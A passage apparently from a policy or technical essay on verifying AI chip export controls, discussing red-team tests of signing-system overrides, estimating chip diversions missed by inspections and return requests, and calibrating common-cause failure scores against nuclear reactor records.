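The same trial could test an override much more cheaply. If a red team uses the company's signing system even once to falsify both the chip and tap records, the shared route exists. If the route worked 10 percent of the time, a red team would fail 30 times in a row only about 4 percent of the time, provided the attempts were independent. After 30 failures, the verifier could therefore argue for a lower probability of success, though a state could be more skilful than the red team. Since the overrides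 affect the result far more than the grades do, a small budget is better spent on testing them.

Checks on exported chips would involve people who are really trying to evade them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that such checks could help test mechanisms for later AI agreements while strengthening American export enforcement. Its methods include on-site inspections (which it calls established), video tours directed by an auditor, and a novel method that requires customers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice.

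If an export agency applied two of these methods to the same customers, it could look for dependence between them. Suppose inspections and return requests both expose 12 diversions of chips, requests alone expose another 8, and inspections alone another 6. If the methods were independent and all diversions were equally hard to find, both would have missed about

8 × 6 / 12 = 4

If later investigations found ten diversions that both methods had missed, it would probably mean that the methods share a weakness or that some diversions are harder for any method to find. Either would matter to a verifier. But these counts are about where chips are, which is easier to check than what they compute, and smugglers may have fewer resources than governments.

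As a simple test of agreement, the host and the verifier could each appoint a team to score the same design separately. Large gaps between their scores would show which questions the host can interpret too favourably. A question on which neutral teams also differ by two grades needs rewriting.

The designers could also compare β′ with failure records for existing equipment. The British gas-cooled reactors that Rowlands and El-Shanawany studied would suit this because they have both UPM estimates and plant records. Assessors could score groups of reactor components on both forms before seeing the records, leaving out the questions that apply only to inspections. This could test only the part of the form that covers accidental failures, since ordinary plant records contain little about deliberate deception.

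Any calibration would need repeating. Zitrou notes that changes in a system's design or operation raise the question of whether even UPM's generic scores need recalibrating, and data centres change much faster than nuclear plants. Results from a trial on one generation of chips might be of little use for the next if the maker had moved the signing function or changed who could update it.
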